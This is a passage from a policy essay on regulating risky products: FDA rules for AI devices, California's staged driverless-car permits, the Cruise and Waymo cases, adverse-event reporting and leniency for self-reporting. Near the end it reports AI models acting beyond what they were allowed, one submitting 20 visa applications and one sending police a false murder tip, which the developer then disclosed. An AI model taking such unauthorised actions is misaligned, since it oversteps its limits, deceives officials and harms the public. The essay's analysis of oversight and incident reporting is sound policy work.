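A few devices may eventually update themselves as they take in new data. The FDA says it will consider change plans for automatic updates and suggests that companies limit how far the software can change. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a change plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

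Generative AI, which produces text or images, fits this system poorly. A change plan must specify the changes and how they will be tested, but a chatbot can give a patient bad advice in more ways than any protocol could list. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device as of June 2026. The agency had given "breakthrough" status, which speeds up development and review, to a patient-facing application from RecovryAI in March.

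In a discussion paper published on 18 August, the FDA (2026) asked how it should assess generative AI medical devices before release and monitor them afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the paper's proposal to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be. Under that proposal, a tool that informs patients would differ greatly in risk from one that can start a clinical order, even if both use the same model. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that gains new tools after release.

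RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. A blog post, Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), describes a federal pilot in which medical AI reaches patients first and evidence of its safety comes later. If that account is right, the government is already trying a form of conditional approval while the FDA is still asking what the rules should be.

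Any such scheme depends on what the FDA can learn after a device is released, and its powers at that stage remain in doubt. In its 2026 funding law, Congress gave the agency 90 days to report which new powers, if any, it needs to oversee how AI devices perform in use.

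## Autonomous vehicles and permits that widen in steps

California allows driverless cars onto its roads in stages. Each permit limits where and when the cars may drive, and officials can narrow or revoke it. A 2023 collision in San Francisco tested whether Cruise, a driverless-taxi company with such permits, would tell its regulators about a failure.

### California's four permissions

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether autonomous vehicles may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. The DMV revised its rules on 28 April 2026. The CPUC's requirements stayed the same, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026).

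The first three steps below come from the California DMV's revised rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. The mileage figures are for ordinary cars.

| Permission | What the company submits | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Safety case, proof that it can pay $5 million in damages, details of test drivers and their training | Trained driver ready to take over, no fares, renewal every two years |
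| Driverless testing | 50,000 test miles with a driver, records of crashes, hard braking and system failures, a plan for dealing with police and firefighters | Named areas, road types, speeds and hours, no fares, renewal every two years |
| Deployment | Another 50,000 miles without a driver, an updated safety case, records of crashes, hard braking and stranded cars | Approved areas and conditions, no expiry date |
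| Paid passenger service | A separate application to the CPUC | Only where the DMV has also approved the service |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In California it must cover equipment failures, the limits of the design, the AI, cybersecurity and daily operations. Whoever prepares the documents for a deployment application signs them under penalty of perjury. The DMV then decides whether the cars pose an "unreasonable risk" of death or injury.

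Fifty thousand miles will expose common faults but is far too short a distance to measure how often the cars would kill someone. Heavy trucks must cover ten times that distance at each stage, a total of one million miles before driverless deployment, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that Aurora and Kodiak received the first truck permits in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed.

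The first permits can be very narrow. When the CPUC first let Cruise charge for driverless rides, the permit covered 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets, according to TaxiPoint's *FULLY AUTONOMOUS FARE PAYING TAXIS ARRIVE*. The cars could drive at up to 30 mph between 10pm and 6am, and had to stay off the road in heavy rain, fog or smoke.

To widen a deployment permit, a company must apply again. Seven kinds of change need approval: a different level of automation, a new type of road, a top speed more than 15 mph higher, a new area, the removal of a restriction (such as one on weather), a new vehicle model, and different days or hours of operation. The company must normally drive another 25,000 test miles and update its safety case.

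New driving software isn't on the list, so a company can replace it without asking the DMV unless the update makes one of those seven changes or adds functions the company never disclosed. California mainly controls where the car drives, whereas the FDA also controls significant changes to a medical device's software. A regulator that limited only an AI agent's tools and users would likewise miss changes to the model.

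For paid rides, the company sends the CPUC a formal letter, which staff review against conditions the commission set in 2020. The review can take months. The CPUC approved Waymo's latest expansion on 14 August, after an application in January and a supplement in May (CPUC, 2026). The DMV had approved the same areas the year before (Maxwell, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, 2026). The CPUC is now revising its own rules and issued a proposed decision in September (CPUC, *Track 1A Decision*, 2026).

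### Admitting what the cars can't do

An application for deployment must list the conditions in which the cars can't drive reliably. The DMV's examples include snow, fog, black ice and construction zones. The company must also certify that the cars can't drive themselves outside the areas it has named.

With these limits, a company loses less by admitting a weakness. A company whose cars can't drive safely in fog would fail a test that required safe driving in all weather. In California it can disclose the problem, get a permit for clear days and apply to remove the restriction later. The permit works like the limited release in the earlier invented example.

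A company has less incentive to disclose that its cars handle a condition poorly when that condition is hard to avoid. A taxi company that stops operating on foggy nights loses some trips, but one that stops driving through construction zones may lose access to large parts of a city at short notice. It therefore has more reason to persuade itself that its cars handle those zones well enough.

Companies must describe to the California DMV how their evidence supports their safety case, but they needn't submit all of it, because the full file may be "highly technical and voluminous", according to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. Like Milgrom's buyer, the DMV may see mainly the most favourable evidence. But it can consult outside experts and request more evidence, which lets it choose some of what it sees.

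The DMV has also dropped its "disengagement" reports, which counted every time a test car left self-driving mode. Some disengagements were routine or precautionary, and the agency concluded that the count gave little insight into safety. Companies now file monthly reports of test drivers' takeovers, but only those in which the driving system malfunctioned or its performance declined. They must report these even if a simulation suggests that no crash would have followed.

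The old count gave companies a reason to discourage cautious takeovers, so the change may make testing safer. But companies now decide which takeovers followed a failure, and the DMV won't routinely see the ones they class as precautions.

### How a permit shrinks

California's 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a permit without suspending it. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the agency can limit a company's fleet size, where and how fast its cars drive, and in what weather. It can also shorten the hours of operation or require a person in the car.

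The DMV normally gives 30 days' notice before it restricts or suspends a deployment permit. It can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", which means someone is substantially likely to suffer a severe injury before an investigation could finish. The company can ask for a hearing, but the order stays in force meanwhile. To have a restriction lifted, the company must send the DMV data on how it has fixed the problem.

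The DMV can also suspend or revoke a permit immediately if the company has misrepresented information about the safety of its driving system. If a company ignores a request for information, the DMV can suspend its permit after giving notice.

A company that reports an accident frankly may therefore lose permission to drive on some roads or at some hours until it fixes the fault, while one that misleads the DMV can lose its whole permit. The milder response encourages honesty, and the 2026 rules make it easier for the DMV to offer, but they don't guarantee it. The DMV decides after the accident how serious the hazard is, and it can still suspend a company that told the truth.

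### Self-certification, the British Act and the UN rules

The United States has no federal equivalent of California's staged permits. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags rather than how well software drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees recalls. California adds its permits to this system, so an applicant must show that its cars meet the federal standards or have an exemption.

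Under self-certification, no federal official decides whether a company can launch, so the company risks little by describing a weakness beforehand. It also has little reason to do so. The company's main federal duty to disclose is to report a safety defect once it identifies one, and California requires a copy of that report on the same day.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for approval before use. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without human supervision, to at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A named company is then responsible for how the vehicle drives. If nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

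The Act makes it a crime for these companies to give false safety information or withhold information that they have a duty to provide. The offence is more serious if someone then dies or is seriously injured in connection with the concealed danger. Individuals can be prosecuted as well as companies. California's perjury rule applies to signed documents in an application, whereas the British offences also cover withholding information and apply after authorisation, when a company may have more to hide.

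Prosecutors would still have to prove what the company knew and withheld. The offences also do little about deliberate ignorance unless regulators specify what a company must investigate. Much of the Act's detail depends on later regulations, and the government chose to issue permits for small pilot services before introducing the full scheme.

A United Nations forum on vehicle rules has drawn up a regulation on automated driving under which assessors audit the maker's safety management system, meaning how it finds hazards, decides what to fix and learns from incidents. They also examine the safety case, test the vehicle and expect reports once it is in use.

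The UN approach reviews the product as well as the company, which avoids a weakness of the FDA's Pre-Cert pilot. It applies only in countries that adopt it, where authorities approve each type of vehicle before sale. The United States isn't a party to the underlying agreement and still lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

### The Cruise collision

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misjudged the type of collision and tried to pull over, dragging her beneath the car. She survived with serious injuries.

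Senior people at Cruise knew about the dragging by the next morning, when the company began to brief officials. Its staff planned to play the car's video and let officials see for themselves what happened, and they didn't point out the dragging. Connection problems seem to have disrupted the video in some of the meetings. The DMV later said it had seen the video only up to the first stop and had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV the full video.

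The company was less open with others. It showed journalists a clip that ended before the dragging, and it stressed the other driver's role. Its first written reports to NHTSA, required by the agency's standing order on crashes, also left out the dragging.

Later that month the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless deployment and testing. It said the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, which was already a ground for immediate suspension. Cruise could still test with a driver at the wheel. It soon halted its driverless service in other cities and recalled its software, and its chief executive resigned.

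Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but didn't find that employees had set out to deceive them. That conclusion calls for some caution because the lawyers were working for Cruise. In a later federal criminal case, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation.

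The company paid three fines: one to settle with prosecutors, who agreed to defer the criminal charge, one to NHTSA over the incomplete crash reports, and one to the CPUC for withholding information. All three were small compared with what its owner, General Motors, had invested in the business. Losing the permits did the company far more harm, and General Motors eventually stopped funding the robotaxi service.

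### Whether staging helped

The case can be seen as a success for staged permits. The DMV took Cruise's driverless cars off the road within weeks, without having to wait for a trial or prove a defect in every car, whereas the FDA took years to withdraw Makena. California had also kept Cruise's early service small, so fewer people were exposed while the company was learning.

But the DMV acted quickly only after it learned of the dragging, which it says it heard about from another agency. The power to withdraw a permit is of little use if the regulator relies on the permit holder to report the incidents that would justify withdrawing it.

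The permits may also have encouraged concealment. That summer the CPUC allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, over the city's objections. After a crash with a fire engine, the DMV then asked Cruise to cut its fleet while it investigated. Cruise was also planning to enter many other cities. Another bad accident could have made it lose both the permission it had just won and the expansion it wanted, so it had a strong motive to play the accident down.

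That motive can't be the whole explanation, because Cruise also left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA and its account to the press, and neither was deciding whether to widen Cruise's permit. But NHTSA could order a recall, and bad publicity could influence California's decision. A company under self-certification would have had similar reasons to keep quiet.

The lawyers' account of poor judgment and hostility to regulators fits the episode better than a deliberate plan does. The car had recorded the accident, firefighters had freed the victim, and several agencies were asking questions, so the truth was very likely to come out. A company that weighed the odds carefully would have described the dragging at the first meeting, although people under pressure to protect an expansion may also judge the odds badly.

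The DMV suspended Cruise after both a dangerous accident and a misleading account of it, so nobody knows what the DMV would have done if Cruise had explained everything the next morning. If Cruise expected a suspension either way, it had little to gain from honesty. The DMV's newer power to restrict part of a permit partly solves this problem, but only if companies believe the DMV will use the milder measure when they come forward.

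### Waymo's published record and its freeway ban

Waymo, now the largest American robotaxi company, has published a description of how it builds its safety case. It also posts crash data for the cities where it operates, and reports that its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers there. Outsiders can check part of this record against the crash reports that Waymo must send to NHTSA. Waymo has the same reason to publish good results as the seller in Grossman's example whose box of apples is nearly full.

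The published safety case mainly explains Waymo's method, so readers can't use it to check every claim about the cars. Waymo also chooses what to compare and how. Crash rates help readers judge the service as a whole, but they show little about dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash.

California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 because of dangerous driving. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another Waymo, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that another driver's video of the Highway 280 incident spread widely on social media.

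The California DMV banned Waymo's robotaxis from freeways on 11 November, less than three months after Waymo won permission to expand. It cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones that continued despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the ban covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the restriction will stay in place until the company corrects the problems.

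Waymo stressed that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and said it was working with the state to resume freeway trips. It also paused freeway trips in its other markets, where California's order did not apply. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the company's second halt to freeway rides in California that year.

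The DMV's response was much narrower than the one Cruise faced, but the rules weren't the only difference between the two cases. Nobody was hurt on Route 101, and the DMV didn't accuse Waymo of misleading it. Waymo now has a reason to explain its failures in detail, because it needs to convince the DMV that it has fixed them.

The public learned of the ban on 17 November, six days after it took effect. For most of that week, the DMV and Waymo knew that the state considered the cars an imminent hazard on freeways, but passengers and other drivers didn't. The delay mattered less in California, where the ban had already removed the danger on freeways, but passengers in other states might have wanted to know sooner.

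Routine reports to the DMV might not have revealed the construction-zone incidents. A company with a deployment permit must report collisions and, every three months, cars that got stuck in traffic lanes and needed rescuing. A car that enters a closed lane and drives out again doesn't clearly belong in either report.

The DMV can also learn of problems from police and the public, which makes it less dependent on what the company volunteers. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The DMV can also demand information after a credible report from the public, including one on social media. These powers work best for driving that other people can see and film, such as a car in a closed lane. The DMV may not learn of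 a fault that appears only in the car's logs unless it knows to ask for it.

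## Reports of harm after release

A developer that considers hiding a risk has to guess how likely the truth is to come out later. In the earlier invented example, raising the chance of discovery from 1/4 to 1/2 halved the penalty needed to keep the developer honest. Post-market surveillance encourages honesty before release mainly by raising this chance.

Before a regulator can link harm from a hidden risk to the developer, someone has to notice the harm, suspect the product and report it. The regulator then has to see a pattern in the reports and trace it to the developer. If each of these five steps has an independent 75% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is about 24%.

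### Three reporting systems

The United States has separate reporting systems for drugs, medical devices and automated driving. In the table, the drug rules come from the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, and the device rules from *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). The crash rules come from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

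| | Drugs | Medical devices | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Drug companies | Manufacturers, importers, and facilities such as hospitals | Manufacturers and operators named by NHTSA |
| What a company must report quickly | Serious and unexpected reactions | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred | Crashes with the system on at any time from 30 seconds before impact |
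| Company's deadline | 15 days | Usually 30 days, or 5 if the danger calls for urgent action | 5 days for serious crashes, the middle of the next month for minor ones |
| What can follow | New warnings, restrictions, withdrawal | Safety notices, recall | Investigation, recall |

A doctor who suspects that a drug has harmed a patient can tell the company or the FDA, but federal law doesn't require it. The company's 15 days to report a reaction begin when it first hears of the reaction, wherever in the world it happened. FDA staff look for reactions reported unusually often with one drug, and the agency lists its suspicions in *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*. The liver deaths among Elevidys patients appeared on this list. A listing means the FDA is looking into a possible link, and the agency may later decide the drug wasn't the cause.

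Device reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched a single system for reports on all the products it regulates, according to Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Launches Unified Adverse Event Monitoring System to Enhance Transparency and Efficiency* (2026). The FDA moved drug reports first and planned to add MAUDE in May.

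NHTSA's crash-reporting order covers self-driving cars and cars with "Level 2" assistance, which steers and brakes while the driver stays responsible. Companies must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For self-driving cars, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing, and companies must report many minor crashes every month.

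The five days begin when the company hears of a crash, even if it hasn't yet verified the information. Late or untruthful reports can bring fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report the worst crashes. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA decided to keep the amended order unchanged for now and said it plans to turn it into a regulation.

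### Harm that never reaches the regulator

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) combined 37 studies from 12 countries. Researchers in each study searched intensively for drug reactions, then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and it was 95% for serious reactions in the hospital studies that looked at them separately.

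Those figures are 20 years old, and *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* treats the extent of under-reporting as unknown. But doctors fail to report even reactions that are hard to miss. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. The national reporting programme received reports of only 4% of the 674 cases over six years. Such low rates aren't inevitable, since reports were made for 72% of the 81 patients with severe skin reactions at one Australian centre.

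The reports that do arrive often leave out basic facts. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* found that the FDA's drug reports were 30% complete, compared with 51% for Denmark's. It also cites an American study in which only 41% of manufacturers' reports included age, sex, date and a medical term for what happened, compared with 86% of those that patients and health workers sent directly. Manufacturers often hear about a reaction second-hand, which may explain much of the gap.

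Under-reporting hides some risks more than others. Suppose each case has an independent 6% chance of being reported to the regulator. If a drug harms 100 people, the regulator can expect about six reports and will almost certainly get at least one. If it harms ten, there is a 54% chance that the regulator gets none. A common harm can also stay hidden if it resembles ordinary illness. Heart attacks were already common among people of the age to take Vioxx, so doctors had little reason to blame the drug for any particular one.

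### Reports on AI medical devices

Babic's team matched 823 AI devices, all cleared through the 510(k) route, to MAUDE and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of them: a laboratory system that identifies microbes and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products are worse than others, because their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting.

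None of the 943 reports included the location of the event, and 32% had no date, compared with 22% of reports on devices in general. Location matters for AI because software that works well in one hospital may do badly with another hospital's patients.

The categories in MAUDE can also be misleading. The database listed two deaths, both of people who used the Dario monitor, but their families didn't blame the device in their accounts. An "injury" report on HeartFlow's heart analysis software was about a missed diagnosis that the company traced to an analyst's mistake. Two reports about a hospital monitoring platform were labelled only as malfunctions, though the platform had failed to send emergency alerts and a repeat could kill someone.

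Other failures would never produce a report. Babic and colleagues imagine software that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 have it. No single patient's result proves the software wrong, because someone with an 80% chance of having the disease may still be healthy. Doctors may also ignore an unhelpful tool without reporting the problem. The researchers suggest that manufacturers report every three months on changes to a device's training data and on where and how people use the device. Manufacturers would also check whether similar patients get similar results.

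*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found harm reports for only 5.2% of the AI devices cleared by July 2023, a lower rate than for other 510(k) devices. AI devices may be safer, but their mistakes may also be harder to recognise, because when software misses a tumour and the radiologist accepts the result, the error looks like the radiologist's.

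### Reports the public can't read

The FDA used to keep many device reports out of MAUDE, its public database. Under a scheme called alternative summary reporting, some manufacturers sent periodic summaries of familiar problems to an internal FDA database instead of filing a public report on each. This spared FDA staff from reading many near-identical reports, but a surgeon who searched MAUDE for problems with surgical staplers would have found only a fraction of the malfunctions the FDA knew about.

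The agency ended the scheme and released the old records after Kaiser Health News, a non-profit news service, wrote about it. Manufacturers can still summarise some malfunctions, but the summaries now go into MAUDE. The old scheme prevented hospitals from comparing products and outsiders from judging whether the FDA had responded properly. It is a poor example of corporate concealment, though, because the companies had told the regulator about the problems, as the rules required.

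NHTSA publishes its crash data every month, but companies can ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and parts of the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports (2026) argues that details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. NHTSA replied that the law requires it to protect trade secrets and that it already limits what companies can claim as confidential.

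Outsiders need the software version to tell whether an update made the cars worse, and the second item to tell whether a company with a staged permit keeps its cars within the permit's limits. A full public account would also give witnesses and police a chance to notice omissions like those in Cruise's first reports.

### Crashes that Ford didn't hear about

In early 2024 two Ford cars in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, killing three people in total. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, found that Ford learned of the first crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later, and of the second when the board's investigators contacted the company about a month after it happened. Ford then reported both to NHTSA, as the order required.

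Ford's cars were already sending it data about how drivers used the system. But Ford hadn't designed those data programmes to detect crashes, and they didn't transmit whether an airbag had inflated.

Tesla filed 2,439 reports on Level 2 crashes between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total. Ford filed 35, and nine other carmakers filed fewer than ten each. Tesla learned of 83% of its crashes from data sent by the cars. Tesla's system may be used more or perform differently. But more than half of new cars from other major manufacturers also had Level 2 equipment, so the NTSB thought the gap was too large for differences between the systems to explain. It concluded that NHTSA's database probably misses many crashes.

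A carmaker that doesn't collect crash data thus has less to report, much as a developer that skips a test has no bad result to disclose. Consumer Reports wants to require companies with the technical ability to monitor their cars to identify and report crashes. That would cover companies in Ford's position, but it could also discourage others from building that ability. The NTSB avoids this problem by recommending that NHTSA require every new car with Level 2 assistance to notify its manufacturer of reportable crashes.

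NHTSA has kept its rule that a company must report a crash once it hears of it from any source. It declined to require reports of near misses, because of the extra work for companies. The order therefore does not cover incidents such as Waymo's drive into the Route 101 closure, where nothing was hit.

### Why counts mislead

Suppose two companies make driver-assistance systems, with these invented figures:

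| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Crash reports | 40 | 10 |
| Miles driven with the system on | 10 million | 500,000 |
| Reports per million miles | 4 | 20 |
| Share of crashes the company hears about and reports | 80% | 10% |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 5 | 200 |

A's system has four times as many crash reports as B's, but B's has five times as many per mile. After adjusting for unreported crashes, B's system is 40 times as dangerous as A's.

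NHTSA doesn't collect mileage under the order, but says it can ask for it when it investigates. It describes the order as an early warning of defects rather than a way to compare companies. The FDA's drug reports similarly don't show how many people took each drug. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* adds that reports tend to surge just after a drug's launch and again when a side effect becomes well known, even if the drug is no more dangerous than before.

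Raw counts can mislead people and discourage honesty. Company A looks bad partly because it searches thoroughly for crashes. If regulators, journalists and customers judge companies by the number of reports, A would improve its reputation by collecting less data. Regulators can reduce this problem by collecting usage figures and asking each company how it finds out about incidents. Aviation regulators also protect some people who report their own mistakes.

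### Searching for harm instead of waiting

All three systems are passive, meaning the regulator waits for someone to report harm. In active surveillance, the regulator searches for harm among everyone who used the product.

After Merck withdrew Vioxx, Congress told the FDA to build an active system for monitoring drug safety. The agency's Sentinel network links insurers and health systems that hold records of prescriptions, diagnoses and hospital stays. Each member keeps its own records but stores a copy in a common format. When the FDA has a question, it sends the members a program to run, and they return summary results without patients' names.

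If the FDA suspects that a drug causes strokes, for example, the program can find people who have just started taking it and similar people who have just started a rival drug. It then compares the stroke rates in the two groups. This works even if no doctor has suspected the drug of causing a patient's stroke. The manufacturer doesn't supply the records, so it can't leave out those that show harm.

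The blood thinner dabigatran shows the difference between the two methods. The FDA received many reports of serious bleeding soon after the drug's launch. It checked insurance and health records through a pilot version of Sentinel and found that new users of dabigatran bled no more often than new users of warfarin, an older drug. Doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding and seldom reported it. A later FDA study of older patients found more bleeding in the gut with dabigatran than with warfarin, but fewer strokes and less bleeding in the brain.

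Sentinel's records also miss harm that nobody diagnosed, and people who take one drug may differ from those who take another in ways the records don't show. FDA staff usually need a suspicion to test, and that often comes from a passive report. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* points out that many warnings still begin with a clinician who thinks an event is worth reporting.

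Insurance records also seldom show which software helped read a scan, so Sentinel is a poor tool for checking AI devices. The Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, proposes two kinds of active checks. Companies would periodically retest their devices on existing data to see whether the results had changed, and health systems would pool performance data in registries that could reveal a decline.

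### What changes with AI services

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can monitor it more closely than a drug company can monitor its drugs. It can log every request and every action an agent takes, which gives it the totals it needs to calculate failure rates. When one customer reports a failure, the company can search for the same failure among customers who never noticed it. It can also replace the model or switch off a dangerous tool for everyone at once, without waiting for each customer to respond to a recall.

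But the logs don't show what happens outside the service. They may record that a chatbot told someone to stop taking a medicine, but not that the person then fell ill.

It can also be hard to work out who is responsible. If an agent sends money to a fraudster, the fault may lie in the model, another company's software that connected it to the bank, instructions planted on a web page or the user's request. The NTSB needed Ford's help to retrieve some of the data from the crashed cars, and Ford needed a special tool from a supplier. An investigator might need records from several companies to reconstruct what one agent did.

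Logs can contain medical details and trade secrets, and some business customers insist that the developer keep no logs. A regulator could borrow Sentinel's method by leaving the logs with the developer and asking it to run a search and return only totals. But an AI developer would be searching for evidence against its own product, whereas Sentinel's insurers don't make the drugs under investigation. The regulator would need a way to check that the developer had kept complete logs and run the search properly. The same problem arises with laws that require AI developers to report incidents.

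Surveillance after release is weakest for open-weight models. Copies on other people's computers send the developer no logs and are almost impossible to recall. Users can also alter a copy, which makes it harder to show that the original model caused the harm. The developer may therefore have less reason to fear that a risk it hides will be traced back to it, and the regulator has more reason to insist on seeing the evidence before release.

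## Audits, penalties and leniency for self-reporting

If developers expect to get away with hiding a risk, a regulator can raise the penalty for concealment, be more lenient with developers who report risks themselves, or conduct audits. It can use these tools under binary, staged or conditional approval.

### The price of owning up

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) studies offenders who can either report themselves or risk being caught. In the earlier invented example, a developer that hides a problem has a one-in-four chance of being caught and losing 400, which is an average loss of 100. If the regulator sets the penalty for self-reporting at 99, the developer loses less on average by reporting the problem.

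The discount barely weakens deterrence, because a developer deciding how careful to be still expects a violation to cost it 99. The regulator also saves the expense of catching those who confess, and offenders face a known penalty instead of an uncertain one. But the regulator must keep looking for those who stay silent. If it stops, the chance of discovery falls, and a penalty of 99 becomes too high to make confessing worthwhile.

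The 99 must cover everything the developer loses by reporting. Before release, those losses include some or all of the permission it wants. The table keeps the earlier figures, a gain of 100 from full release and a loss of 400 from discovery, and shows the fine at which the developer would break even by reporting. The regulator must set the fine slightly lower to make reporting the better choice.

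| Response to disclosure | What the developer loses | Break-even fine, 1/10 chance of discovery | Break-even fine, 1/4 chance | Break-even fine, 1/2 chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 100 | Hiding pays even with no fine | 0 | 100 |
| Limited release worth 40 | 60 | Hiding pays even with no fine | 40 | 140 |
| Full release after a delay that costs 10 | 10 | 30 | 90 | 190 |

When detection is weak, leniency works only for problems that the developer can fix quickly.

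Leniency can also fail because the regulator controls only part of what a developer loses. Suppose that 150 of the 400 comes from lawsuits and lost customers, and that the developer loses this amount whether it reports the danger or is found out. Even if the regulator waives the whole fine, the developer then loses 150 by reporting and an average of 100 by hiding. Reporting leads to a smaller expected loss only if the chance of discovery exceeds three in eight. The regulator could reduce the outside losses by keeping the report confidential, but then the public wouldn't learn of the danger.

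A company may also wait to see whether anyone is close to discovering a problem before reporting it. If a late report reduces the penalty as much as an early one, the company loses little by staying silent until a journalist asks about the problem.

### Leniency for polluters and pilots

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers a version of this bargain in its Audit Policy. A company that finds a violation, reports it promptly and fixes it can avoid the punitive part of the fine, though the agency can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. Companies that found the problem through a systematic search get a larger reduction than those that found it by chance.

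The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. It also excludes violations that the company found through legally required monitoring or reported only when the government was about to discover them. The EPA may decline to recommend criminal charges against a company that qualifies, but individual managers can still face prosecution.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement. This supports Kaplow and Shavell's point that leniency depends on a credible threat of enforcement. But Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found that the violations companies reported were typically less serious than those the EPA found itself, and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. Companies may have had fewer serious violations to report, but they also had less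 reason to report them, since the worst cases don't qualify for leniency and can lead to lawsuits.

An AI regulator with a similar policy might therefore hear mostly about small problems. It could offer better terms to developers that report serious dangers before release, when nobody has been hurt.

American aviation offers leniency mainly to individuals. Before TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly avoided crashing. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. After the crash, the FAA set up a confidential reporting system for such near misses. Pilots might not trust the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports.

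NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares the lessons from a report. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, a pilot who reported it to NASA in time can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the violation may stay on record. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports about crimes and accidents to the authorities. A pilot with a recent earlier violation may not qualify either.

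The system collects reports of the kind of near miss that NHTSA's crash order leaves out. A similar body for AI could take reports from engineers who saw an agent try something dangerous and fail. Such a body couldn't replace a developer's duty to report, because anonymous reports make it hard for a regulator to act against a particular product, and volunteers report only some of what happens.

### An AI company reports itself

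In October 2026 Anthropic told the US government about unauthorised actions by its models. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. Philadelphia police said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder. Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September and published a report on several of them the day after it contacted the State Department.

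The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, responded that all AI companies must report such incidents immediately. It called this "not optional" and said it would not tolerate delay. But Curi and colleagues note that it didn't explain how it would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting a week later, though one of its leaders is to build a system for companies to report breaches and other problems.

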